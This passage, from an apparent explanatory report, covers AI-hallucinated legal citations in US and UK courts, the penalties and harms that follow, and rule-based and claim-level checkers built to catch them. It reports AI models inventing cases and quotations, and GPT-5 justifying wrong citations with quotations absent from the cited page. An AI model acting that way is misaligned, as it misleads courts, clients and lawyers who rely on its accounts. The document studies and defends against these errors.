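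The Stanford figure should be interpreted with some care. One detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings, so the researchers calibrated their method with filings from Charlotin's database that were known to contain hallucinations. Complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, also mostly set out facts, so a model has fewer chances to invent a case in a complaint than in a brief.

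Part of the fall comes from cases being logged late. The database grew by 150 cases between its 10 October update and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. At the present pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, but later additions will raise that figure, and probably the third quarter's too. The gap of 86 cases between the first and third quarters is wide enough that some of the decline is probably real.

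Courts also take time to rule on filings, often many months. A Florida appeals court ruled in August 2026 on briefs it had questioned in January. The third-quarter figure is therefore weak evidence about the models people were using that quarter.

The number of false citations that go unnoticed is even more uncertain. The UNC Law Library points out that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", and then only if the court wrote about it. The Ninth Circuit's order in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case, describes a brief that cited two invented decisions and nearly went unnoticed. The government's lawyers did not flag them, and both sides then asked the court to decide the case without a hearing. The court refused, and one of the asylum-seekers' lawyers found the invented cases while preparing to argue. When the judges looked at briefs in two other pending appeals by the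 same firm, they found five more citations to cases that do not exist, including one to "Eduardo v. Garland", which the first brief had also cited.

Courts sometimes accept an invented case. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out an order that had favored a party who seemed to rely on AI-generated citations. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes the order as apparently the first known ruling of its kind. An appeal brought that error to light, but many losing parties do not appeal.

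The mix of errors may be changing too. Robert links to a Law.com article of 16 November 2026 whose headline suggests that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. Some judges had the same impression earlier in the year. In February, Elrod wrote that hallucinations now often take the form of invented quotations or legal rules attributed to real cases. The brief in that case contained 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misstatements. For example, it cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanction, when the court in *Lewis* had upheld one.

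The Florida briefs followed the same pattern. In *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association*, Judge Rothstein-Youakim (2026) counted 46 hallucinations in them. At least 31 involved real cases that did not contain the words or rule attributed to them, and the opinion names only one invented case.

Such a shift would lower Charlotin's count even if lawyers and litigants made as many false statements as before, because misrepresented holdings are harder to spot. The Ninth Circuit warns that such inaccuracies may "prove more dangerous to our profession in the long run" for that reason. But they are not new. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* already includes seven misrepresented cases, which attracted much less attention than the invented ones. Showing that subtle errors are replacing crude ones would require comparing the two over time in a fair sample of filings, and the judges were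 describing only the briefs in front of them. Charlotin is probably right about invented cases, but his broader claim that the problem is not a major one is harder to accept because his count includes only the errors that courts caught.

### The United Kingdom tracker

Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate list of cases in the United Kingdom. In February 2025 he knew of two or three. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the list reached 100 in October 2026.

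Lee's rules for inclusion are looser than Charlotin's. He includes confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, along with related incidents of false citation, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly. He also counts research entries, so the 100 may not be 100 separate judgments. Comparing his total with the British part of Charlotin's database would therefore be of little use.

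By Lee's provisional count, 24 percent of the entries come from the Employment Tribunal, 21 percent from the First-tier Tribunal and 17 percent from the High Court. People who represent themselves, known in Britain as litigants in person, account for 64 percent. That group includes companies without a lawyer and lawyers acting for themselves. Lawyers and their teams account for 18 percent, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

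These percentages cannot show who makes the most mistakes. If litigants in person file most of the AI-written documents in a tribunal, they will make up most of the list even if they are as careful as lawyers. Judges may also check citations more closely when they come from someone without legal training. The Employment Tribunal may come first because many people appear there without a lawyer, or because its decisions are easier to find. To work out an error rate, Lee would need to know how many filings involved AI and how many of those contained a false citation that nobody reported, and no court collects either number.

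The British cases show that professionals make these errors as well as amateurs. The November 2026 blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quoted a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who had cited an invented case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, a person can pick up a fabricated citation without choosing to consult a legal assistant.

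### Clients

A client can lose a case over citations they never saw. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, the defendant's lawyer kept filing false citations after the court had warned him. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla struck out the defendant's submissions and entered a default judgment, so the other side won without a ruling on whether its claims were right. The client's remaining remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

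That outcome followed repeated misconduct. A more limited harm is losing a lawyer partway through a case. The law firm Steptoe reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* after finding that both sides had cited invented cases. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that another federal judge barred the plaintiffs' lawyer from representing them in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Somebody then has to pay for a new lawyer to learn the case from the beginning.

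Other judges have tried to protect the client. In the Florida appeal, the lawyer, Kenneth Keefe, went more than a month without responding to an order to explain his citations. The judges worried that his clients knew nothing about it, so they had a copy of their next order sent to the clients' last known addresses. They allowed a new brief, decided the appeal on that brief, and forbade Keefe to pass the penalties on to his clients. The clients lost on the merits. The asylum-seekers in *LNU* won their petition despite the false citations in their brief.

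### Opponents and judges

An opponent has to look up every citation, read the real cases and explain to the court what is wrong. In *Rothstein-Youakim*, Keefe cited *Miami Country Day School v. Bakst* for the rights of people who buy property in good faith, but that case is about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption. After U.S. Bank's lawyers pointed out problems with two other cases, Keefe's reply brief added fifteen more hallucinations.

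Courts increasingly make lawyers pay for filing unchecked AI output. Mealey's *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (2026) describes an early 2026 New York order that imposed small fines and a larger payment to the other side. Loudon (2026) reports a later order in which a New York appeals court sent the money to a state fund that protects clients. Rothstein-Youakim lists several more.

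| 2026 decision | Penalty | Other side's legal fees |
|---|---|---|
| *Heimkes*, federal court, Alabama | – | $55,597 |
| *Whiting*, Sixth Circuit | $15,000 | In full |
| New York appeals court | $8,000 for the lawyer, $2,500 for the firm | – |
| New York trial court | $1,000 for each of two lawyers | $8,000 |
| *Capital Standard*, Florida appeals court | $1,500 | For answering the false brief, amount to follow |

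The fees are often much larger than the fines, and they depend on how much the opponent had to check. The largest sum that Vaquill found for an American lawyer was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, though such totals can include both fees and penalties. A lawyer's conduct after the misuse is discovered also affects the penalty. Of Keefe's $1,500, $1,000 was for misusing AI and $500 was for answering late. In *LNU*, the two lawyers each had to pay $2,500 and could not practise before the court for six months, largely because they had blamed typing errors and denied using AI.

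Parties recover nothing for errors they miss in the other side's filings, and courts have started to admonish lawyers for failing to spot fake citations there, according to an ABA Journal report quoted in Currier (2026). The report adds that judges in at least two cases refused to award fees. Lawyers who never use AI may therefore have to check opponents' filings for its mistakes, at their own clients' expense. Parties usually try to recover such costs from whoever signed the filing, although the insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI.

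Judges and their staff repeat much of the same work. In Florida, they wrote an order documenting all 46 hallucinations and asked Keefe to supply every case with the relevant passage highlighted. Rothstein-Youakim complains of time spent "sloshing through bilge" that should have gone to deciding cases. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer blamed the false quotations on inaccurate summaries from free websites, so the judges checked those sites' summaries of the cases in the brief. They found none of the quotations there and fined the lawyer $2,500. Courts see fines partly as repayment for this time, but the people whose cases are delayed receive nothing.

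### People without lawyers

Self-represented litigants make up about 60 percent of the American entries in Charlotin's database. Courts often let them off with a warning at first, but a sanction can mean losing the case. A Florida appeals court dismissed all of one man's consolidated appeals and barred him from filing again in the related probate disputes unless a lawyer reviewed and signed the papers, according to RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*.

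Another Florida court imposed a similar ban in May 2026 and rejected the idea that disability law entitled the litigant to use AI (Perez, 2026, *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI*). The court also required him to have a lawyer appear in his pending cases to avoid dismissal. The ban protects opponents and judges from more false citations. But it may completely deny access to the court to someone who cannot afford a lawyer, while a lawyer who pays the median $3,000 can usually keep working.

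People without lawyers may also have to answer false citations from the other side's lawyer. In *Russell v. Mells*, the plaintiff had no lawyer, and the defence lawyer's filing cited one case that appeared to be invented and misquoted two others. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-Represented Plaintiff Files Lawsuit, Court Spots AI-Hallucinated Citations* (2025), the appeals judges found the errors themselves. They referred the lawyer to the Florida Bar.

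## Rule-based checks of citations, quotations and format

A program can use fixed rules to do much of the checking that the judges in *Russell v. Mells* did themselves. It extracts each citation, puts it into a standard form, looks it up in a database and compares the case name, court and year. If it has the text of the opinion, it can also search for the quoted words and check the page number. It can then look up whether the case is still good law.

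### From text to a database match

Extraction relies on the fixed form of citations. In 428 F.2d 1071, for example, a known reporter abbreviation stands between two numbers. The nonprofit Free Law Project and Harvard's Library Innovation Lab developed Eyecite, a free program that finds such patterns. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the documentation for its CourtListener lookup service, the developers analysed more than 50 million citations to build the list of abbreviations. The list lets the program reject "33 Umbrella 422", which has the right form but names no real reporter.

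Later mentions of a case are harder to extract. After the first full citation, a lawyer may write only "the Miranda case", "Miranda, supra" or "id., at 508" (Gao, 2025, *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*). *Id.* means the source just cited, and *supra* means one cited earlier. A program that ties an *id.* to the wrong case will search the wrong opinion for the quotation. Eyecite can group mentions of the same case. The example on its page at PyPI, the Python software site, links "1 U.S. 2", "1 S.Ct. 2" and "Id." to one case printed in two reporters.

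The next step is to standardise the reference, for example by turning "576 US 644" into "576 U.S. 644". Some abbreviations are ambiguous. "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, and two of the three have a case at volume 1, page 150.

CourtListener's service extracts, standardises and looks up citations in one request, and returns a code for each. Free Law Project launched it in April 2024 as a guardrail against invented citations, with nearly ten million citations in its database (Lissner, 2024, *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*). The database now has about 18 million.

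| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | CourtListener has a match | 576 U.S. 644, *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| 300 | More than one case matches | 1 H. 150 |
| 400 | The reporter is unknown | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | The form is correct, but CourtListener has no match | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 429 | The service did not look it up | The 251st citation in one request |

Developers have to treat a citation that returns code 429 as unchecked, not as passed. This matters for long documents, since the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. Code 200 means only that the volume, reporter and page match a real case. The service returns that case's record, and the developer still has to compare the case name with the one in the brief.

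The service does not look up statutes, but *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a program that does. It extracts the name, number and wording of each cited statute, finds the real statute with the most similar wording, and compares the two by fixed rules. A small language model measures the similarity, so the check is only partly rule-based. The researchers also use the share of citations that pass as a reward in training, so the same test can help improve a model as well as check its answers.

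### The grand jury citation

The false citation "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)" shows why a lookup alone is not enough.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Form | Passes: a volume, a known reporter and a page |
| Existence | Passes if the lookup accepts any page of a case: it leads to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* |
| Case name | Fails |
| Court | Passes: *Malcolm* is also a Second Circuit decision |
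| Year | Passes: *Malcolm* is also from 1993 |

The false citation points to page 348, which is inside the *Malcolm* opinion but is not its first page. A later asbestos ruling on the New York Courts website cites *Malcolm* as 995 F.2d 346, with pinpoints to pages 350 and 351. A lookup that accepts only first pages may find nothing, and would then flag the citation without identifying the case on that page. Comparing the names shows that the model attached a grand jury case's name to an asbestos case. Searching by name alone would not have exposed the error, because several real cases are called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*.

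Case names rarely match letter for letter, so a program needs some tolerance when comparing them. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI extracts citations with an OpenAI model, looks them up in CourtListener and requires the names to be 80 percent similar. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) reports a hands-on test in which the tool took about 50 seconds to check the filing from *Mata v. Avianca* and flagged all the invented cases.

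It also flagged genuine citations in one of the reviewer's own briefs. The brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where CourtListener has "United States Department of Justice", which lowered the similarity to 71.7 percent. A 70 percent threshold would have let this citation through, but also more false names that resemble the real one. Spelling out common abbreviations before the comparison seems better. The reviewer did not mind the false alarms, preferring caution. That is reasonable for a lawyer who can look up a flagged case in a minute, but less so for a tenant whose assistant withholds any answer that fails a check.

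### Quotations and page numbers

Searching an opinion for the quoted words can expose small but serious changes. In an example from Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026), a brief about sanctions quoted a Second Circuit decision as requiring fault "of the sanctioned party", but the court had written "of the deponent", meaning the person giving testimony.

An exact search also rejects some good quotations. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions about Canadian federal law and had a model answer them with quotations from the statutes. The model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied, as lawyers do. For example, one answer about Canada's ban on foreign home buyers quotes the start of the definition of "non-Canadian" and then skips to item (b), on corporations. The researchers therefore sorted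 quotations into six levels.

| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| Exact | The same characters appear in the statute |
| Normalised | The text matches after the program ignores spacing and emphasis |
| Cleaned | The text matches after it also ignores quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation |
| Assembled | The quotation joins separate fragments, each of which is in the statute word for word |
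| Partial | At least half of the fragments are in the statute |
| Unsupported | None of the above |

The researchers removed any question with a quotation at the last two levels. They then trained a small model on the data and checked its quotations in the same way. Of 344 quotations, 68.9 percent matched the statute word for word, apart from spacing, and 80.2 percent were traceable to it once the program allowed for reformatting and joined fragments. A plain text search would therefore have flagged about 107 quotations, more than a third of them wrongly, because about 39 were traceable.

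The tolerance can let a false quotation through, because each fragment may be genuine. Suppose a statute reads "A tenant may not, while the lease is in force, withhold rent." An answer that quotes it as "A tenant may … withhold rent" passes at the assembled level. Showing the omitted words next to the quotation would let a reader notice the missing "not."

A program can easily check a pinpoint citation if the brief quotes the opinion and the program has the page numbers, because it can search the cited page for the quoted words. If the brief only paraphrases, a fixed rule can confirm little more than that the page falls within the opinion. The page numbers may also be missing. Of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' agents retrieved, 19.9 percent had no usable text or no page numbers.

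*Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (Palin, 2026) explains why CourtListener lacks volume and page numbers for some decisions. CourtListener collects new decisions from court websites, but a decision has no volume or page number until a publisher prints it in a reporter, often much later. About 20 states avoid the problem by giving decisions neutral citations, which do not depend on a printed book. For the rest, Free Law Project is scanning reporters published since 2018, when an earlier Harvard collection ends. By April 2026 it had scanned more than 200,000 pages and was aiming for 2.5 million by the fall. Filevine, a legal software company, uses CourtListener's collection for its citation checker and licenses the missing page numbers from elsewhere.

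### Whether the case is still good law

A citator is a service that records how later decisions have treated a case, such as whether they overruled or criticised it. Looking up a case's status in a citator is a fixed test, but someone first has to decide that status. Gao explains that the major publishers employ lawyers to read the thousands of decisions American courts issue each day, and charge accordingly.

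Commercial citators often disagree about whether one decision treats another negatively. Legal Tech Monitor describes a 2018 study by Paul Hellyer, a law librarian at William & Mary, of 357 citations that at least one of three citators had labelled as negative treatment. All three agreed on only 53. Hellyer counted missed, mislabelled and wrongly described treatments as failures, and found failure rates of 33 percent for LexisNexis's Shepard's, 38 percent for Westlaw's KeyCite and 72 percent for Bloomberg Law's BCite. The study is old, and the rates would be lower across all citations because the sample contained only disputed or negative treatments. Still, a program that relies on one citator will miss some bad law.

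Free Law Project is building a free citator for CourtListener. In 2025 it tested whether language models could recognise when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another, using 149 overruled opinions in a set of about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long out of date, was the only model to find more than 90 percent of them without too many false alarms. Overruling by the Supreme Court is only a small part of what a citator has to cover. Free Law Project promised in *Our 2025 Director's Letter* to launch the citator in 2026, but CourtListener still lacked one when Liu and colleagues wrote that year.

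Even if a case's status is correct, it can mislead when it applies to the whole opinion, as it would have with the *Reynolds* case that Lexis+ AI cited. Filevine's citator instead lets a lawyer select a passage and searches for later decisions that conflict with it. Its product manager conceded that a lawyer who checks one passage might not learn that a higher court had reversed the case on another point.

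### Checks on form and on references to a known source

A schema is a machine-readable list of the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) used one to turn 328,605 Italian tax judgments into structured records. DeepSeek V3, a cheap general-purpose model, read each judgment and listed the legal issues, facts, judge's reasoning and references.

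A program then checked the form of each record. Fewer than 3 percent had syntax errors, such as an unclosed tag. Fewer than 5 percent broke the schema, for example by giving a reference a type other than legislation, case law, legal principle or administrative practice. When a record failed, the researchers ran the judgment through the model again until the record passed. Rerunning can work only because the model gave different answers to the same input, even at settings meant to prevent this. A record with an invented judgment number can still pass, because the program checks only the record's form.

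The researchers therefore also checked whether each reference occurs in the judgment. The program tries three tests in turn and keeps the reference if it passes any of them:

1. It searches the judgment for the text of the reference, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
2. It uses a citation parser called Linkoln to convert the references in the record and the judgment into standard identifiers, and compares them.
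3. It searches for the reference's number, and then for its year within 100 characters of that number.

Legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or identifier. The program keeps a principle only if it appears both in the judgment and on a list of 182 recognised principles that tax-law experts drew up.

Two experts checked the results on 50 judgments, from which the model had extracted 264 references.

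| | Removed by the program | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated references | 29 | 2 |
| Genuine references | 7 | 226 |

Recall is 94 percent, precision is 81 percent and the false positive rate is 3 percent. The share of hallucinated references fell from 11.7 to 0.9 percent.

Recall is lower for ordinary citations. Twenty of the 31 hallucinated references were supposed principles, and 12 of those were phrases that occur in the judgment but are not legal principles. The program removed all 20 and caught 9 of the other 11. The two it missed were invented court decisions whose number and year occur together in the judgment, but with a different court. The third test ignores the court, so it has the same weakness as a lookup that ignores the case name.

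The false positive rate was low in large part because every genuine reference had to be in the judgment, and the program had the whole judgment. To have the same advantage, a program that checks an American brief would need every published decision in the country.

The experts also considered about a quarter of the references that passed to be irrelevant to the issue they were attached to, and about a fifth of the model's explanations of why the judge had cited a source were wrong. A search for names and numbers would not have found these mistakes.

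### Rules that restrict or block an answer

Developers can also set rules for the answer as a whole, such as requiring it to name a state, a date and at least one source. If the state is Texas and the only source is a D.C. Circuit decision, a jurisdiction filter can stop the *Javins* answer before the tenant in Houston reads it. The filter would also stop a lawyer's legitimate comparison with D.C. law, so a warning may be better than a block for lawyers.

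Date filters depend on good records. A filter would catch Michigan's outdated benefits formula only if somebody had recorded its cut-off date.

A rule that blocks any legal statement without a source would have helped with the Westlaw answers that stated overruled law and cited nothing. But a model can satisfy the rule by attaching any real case, even if it cites *Miranda* for a statement about same-sex marriage. Requiring a notice is the easiest rule to enforce, because the program can add the same sentence to every answer. A notice that the answer covers only Texas, or that a court deadline may apply, could prompt a tenant to ask for help, but it does not correct errors in the answer.

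*Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) combines several of these rules in a prototype for Indian law. The prototype stores judgments and statutes as a graph, a set of records joined by labelled links such as "cites" and "overrules". After a model drafts an answer, a program checks that each cited case is in the graph, that no later case in the graph overrules it and that no cited statute has been repealed. If the answer fails, the model may revise it up to twice. If it still fails, the system declines to answer. If two cited cases conflict, the user receives the answer with a warning.

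The test was very small. Bose submitted ten case names, eight real ones from the graph's 51 Supreme Court judgments and two invented ones. The program classified all ten correctly, which is unsurprising for a lookup in such a short list. Bose also put ten legal questions to the full system. Seven timed out on an ordinary computer, and only one of the other three produced citations to check.

Bose's worked example shows how such a check depends on its data. A person whose bail application has failed asks whether they can apply again, and the answer cites section 439 of India's Code of Criminal Procedure. The program looks up the section and reports that it has not been repealed. The rule works as designed, but the record is out of date because India replaced that code in July 2024. The old code still governs some earlier proceedings.

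### Why a missing case may be real

When the prototype cannot find a case, it returns the message "Citations not found in graph. Possible hallucination." A citation to a real Indian judgment outside the 51 would trigger the same message. Bose acknowledges that a missing path does not mean a claim has no basis in law.

Larger databases have the same problem to a lesser extent. CiteCheck AI could not verify decisions that had only a Westlaw number, and it gave LawNext's reviewer the same message for them as for cases he had made up. A recent decision may be in CourtListener without its reporter citation because the volume has not been printed or scanned yet. A lawyer may also have mistyped one digit in the citation of a real case.

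Even a small gap in the database matters when invented cases are rare. If 20 of 1,000 citations are invented and the database lacks 3 percent of the real ones, the lookup fails for the 20 invented cases and about 29 real ones. The missing cases also tend to be the less familiar ones that newer models cite.

The accurate message is therefore "not found in this database", with a list of other places to look. Software agents can search some of those places. A tenant without a Westlaw subscription may have nowhere else to look, in which case the citation stays unverified.

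### Real cases that do not support the claim

Misrepresented holdings are harder for software to detect than invented cases, according to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026). Fixed rules compare names, numbers and words, but whether a case supports a statement depends on what the court decided and why.

A brief that Filevine used to demonstrate its checker said that the Eleventh Circuit had "squarely held" that "100% healed" policies violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Such policies bar employees from returning to work until they fully recover. The case is real and the opinion contains the phrase "100% healed", so the citation would pass both a lookup and a search for the quoted words. But Legal Tech Monitor reports that the phrase appears only where the court describes the plaintiff's request to return to full duty.

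## Checking each claim against the source it cites

The "100% healed" brief passes every fixed test, so someone has to compare its sentence with what the court decided. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports the same kind of error in 933 of the 2,203 court matters on a public tracker of AI hallucinations, where someone had cited a real authority for a statement it does not support.

In a claim check, a model compares each claim separately with the source it cites. The developer can then show the verdict to the reader, have a model correct the claim, or withhold the answer.

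The idea of checking each claim comes from research on general chatbots. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli explain in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) that FActScore, from 2023, splits a text into small facts and measures the share that outside evidence supports. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes chain-of-verification, in which a model answers questions about its own draft separately, so that the answers depend less on the draft's wording.

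### Splitting the answer and judging support

Each claim has to keep its full meaning when it stands alone. Suppose an answer reads, "In the District of Columbia, a tenant may owe less rent if the landlord neglects repairs, unless the violations are minor." A careless split could produce "A tenant may owe less rent if the landlord neglects repairs," which omits the place and the exception. The checker would then approve a broader claim than the answer made.

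Splitting an answer into claims seems to be the easier step. Das and colleagues used GPT-4 to split answers about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code, and a legal expert reviewed the resulting claims. They report an accuracy of about 98 percent, but they also count 838 valid claims out of 968, which is 87 percent. Neither figure accounts for claims that GPT-4 missed.

GPT-4 was much worse at judging the claims. It recognised about 78 percent of the supported ones but only 9 of the 31 that contradicted the law. Roughly seven in eight of the claims it flagged as contradicting the law did not. That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models probably do better.

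Checkers sometimes misjudge claims that contain negatives, and changing their instructions can reduce serious errors. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a checker for spoken legal and medical claims. When the researchers asked it directly for a verdict on 141 claims, it made 13 serious errors. In ten of these, it called a true claim false, and most of those claims contained words like "can't" or "don't need". When they had it restate the claim and quote the source before comparing the two, it made 5 serious errors.

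A passage can also fully support a claim but no longer be law, as with *Casey* and the "undue burden" standard. *CaseFacts* (2026), a test built on summaries of Supreme Court decisions, therefore has a separate label, "overruled", for claims that rely on an overturned holding.

### The right case but the wrong page

*Is this Citation on Point?* tests whether models can tell a source that supports a statement from one that only shares its topic. The researcher took genuine citations from court opinions and briefs, replaced some with citations to a different case, and changed only the page number in others. Fourteen model configurations read the cited text and judged whether it supported the statement. They caught 93 to 100 percent of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs.

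A stricter prompt told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a shared topic as support. The table gives results for court opinions, in percent.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Good citations flagged | Caught, strict prompt | Flagged, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning mode) | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
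| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |

The strict prompt made every model more likely to flag both good and bad citations. Some altered pages may support the statement by chance, but probably few do. Legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the test's labels for opinions 88 percent of the time.

The models also sometimes gave false reasons for their verdicts. One passage quoted a decision about a Trump casino for the idea that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the citation had been altered to point to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation and supported its verdict with a quotation that is not on the page. In about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that is not there. A lawyer who read only GPT-5's explanation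 would have found it convincing.

Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation. In 92 percent of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. An ordinary text search would have flagged these, so it makes sense to run fixed tests like this first and have the model check the paraphrases.

### GANDR's drafter and critic

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, built a claim check into a legal assistant. Two of the five authors work for Anytime AI, a legal AI company. The system works in these steps:

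1. A search program finds eight passages and gives them to a model called the Drafter, along with the question.
2. The Drafter writes five labelled blocks: a conclusion, the legal rule, an explanation, an application to the facts, and the conclusion again. Every claim in the explanation and application must end with a citation to one of the passages.
3. A fixed program tests the structure. It checks that the five blocks are in order and that neither conclusion is empty.
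4. A second model, the Critic, receives the question, the passages and the draft, but never the Drafter's reasoning. It splits the explanation and application into claims and labels each one supported, partial, unsupported or miscited.
5. If the structure is right, the system releases the answer together with the Critic's labels. Otherwise the Drafter tries again with the Critic's instructions, for up to three rounds.

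The labels don't affect whether the system releases an answer. It will release one full of unsupported claims if the blocks are in order, and the reader has to notice the labels. After three failed rounds, the system returns the last draft marked as failed. Qian and colleagues call this failing closed, but a product would still have to withhold the marked draft.

The GANDR evaluation used 185 items from existing legal benchmarks, on subjects from contracts to constitutional law. Its main measure, strict accuracy, requires a separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, to judge that the answer reaches the right conclusion. The answer must also contain at least one citation, and every citation must lead to one of the eight passages. An answer with the right conclusion therefore fails if it contains one invented reference, but it can still pass if it cites one of those passages for the wrong claim.

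GANDR and five other systems used the same small open model. In the last column, faulty citation formatting, such as the wrong kind of brackets, does not count against a system.

| System | Right conclusion | Strict accuracy | Strict, format forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, plain prompt | 57.3% | 38.4% | 56.2% |
| One model, five blocks and a self-check | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| One model, improved search | 60.5% | 43.2% | 60.0% |
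| Researcher and writer agents | 58.4% | 21.6% | 34.6% |
| Draft, review and rewrite in one conversation | 51.4% | 21.6% | 38.4% |
| GANDR | 71.9% | 70.8% | 71.9% |

GANDR's lead of 11.3 points over the best baseline is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). The low strict scores for the plain prompt and the improved search came almost entirely from formatting. The two multi-step systems had a more serious problem. In one, the researcher agent invented names for legal sources and the writer agent cited them.

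The test measures only how well GANDR cites text that someone has already supplied. Qian and colleagues built the search index partly from the test items' own background texts, so it usually contained the passages an answer needed. In practice, a tenant who asks about withholding rent does not supply the relevant statute with the question.

GANDR cost 3.0 to 3.3 times as much as the best baseline on OpenAI's models. With GPT-5.4, it cost about $10.30 for all 185 items, or less than six cents each. Its lead was smaller on that model, at 80.0 percent against 76.8 percent.

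### Why the audit did not make the answers better

GANDR's lead does not appear to come from the Critic. In 98.6 percent of runs, the Drafter's text passed the structural test in the first round, and the system released it unchanged. The other 13 runs failed all three rounds, so no answer passed because of a rewrite. Qian and colleagues credit no accuracy gain to the audit.

The researchers attribute the lead to the Drafter's set-up and the release rule. For the answers released in the first round, the main difference from the best baseline was that the baseline's prompt had six extra lines telling the model to check itself. Those lines may have made the baseline's answers worse. They did not run the baseline without those lines, so nobody knows how much of the lead the lines explain.

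An earlier release rule did depend on the audit, releasing an answer only if at least 95 percent of its claims passed verification. Under that rule, strict accuracy fell by 22.7 points, to 48.1 percent. Only 3.6 percent of runs passed in the first round, most of the rest went through every rewrite, and 92.7 percent of all runs ended marked as failed. The researchers scored the final drafts even when a run failed, so the drop came from worse text, not refusals. The Critic's verdicts were too unreliable for such a high threshold, and each unnecessary rewrite by the Drafter risked making a good answer worse.

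### What the Critic's labels are worth

Two law-trained annotators, both collaborators on the project, labelled 148 claims without seeing the Critic's verdicts. They agreed on 131, and those labels became the answer key. The Critic flagged poorly supported claims with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.88. It was much worse at naming the problem, matching the annotators' exact label only 46 percent of the time.

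The Critic's recall is probably lower in ordinary use than the reported figure. The researchers sampled equal numbers of claims from each of its four labels, so about three-quarters of the sample were claims it had flagged. The published figures imply that the annotators agreed on 35 of the claims it had cleared and judged 11 of those to be poorly supported. If the Critic cleared four claims in five and made mistakes at the same rates, its recall would be only about 39 percent. This estimate is rough because it rests on 35 claims, but readers should still check the source when the Critic labels a claim "supported".

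Qian and colleagues published the audit of one answer about a co-marketing contract. The answer includes the claim "Either party may terminate for material breach", citing clause 7. The Critic labelled this claim partial because the clause mentions breach but does not specify "either party". If the contract gives that right to only one of the two companies, the other could read the answer, end the contract and find itself in breach. A yes-or-no check might well have passed the claim, since the clause covers the right subject and most of the words match.

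In that example, the question was whether the contract deals with ownership of intellectual property. The system answered that it does not, citing clause 9, which covers revenue sharing. The Critic labelled this unsupported, and the system released the answer anyway. The label is correct, but the answer may still be right, since no single clause can show that a subject is missing from a contract. A checker would have to search the whole document. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their labels handle such claims badly.

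### A checker that corrects the answer

*Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that can change the text it checks. A small open model answered 231 questions using five retrieved articles of law. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, split each answer into claims.

A citation gate first applies fixed rules to each claim. It checks that the cited article is among the five. It also searches the article for signs of an obligation or exception, such as the Vietnamese for "must", "must not" and "except", and fails any claim that does not reflect them. GPT-4o-mini then compares the remaining claims with the articles they cite.

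| Verdict | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Citation failure | The cited article is not among those retrieved | Rewrite |
| Condition failure | The claim ignores an obligation or exception | Leave unchanged |
| Contradicted | The article conflicts with the claim | Rewrite |
| Not addressed | The article does not deal with the point | Leave unchanged |
| Supported | The article supports the claim | Leave unchanged |

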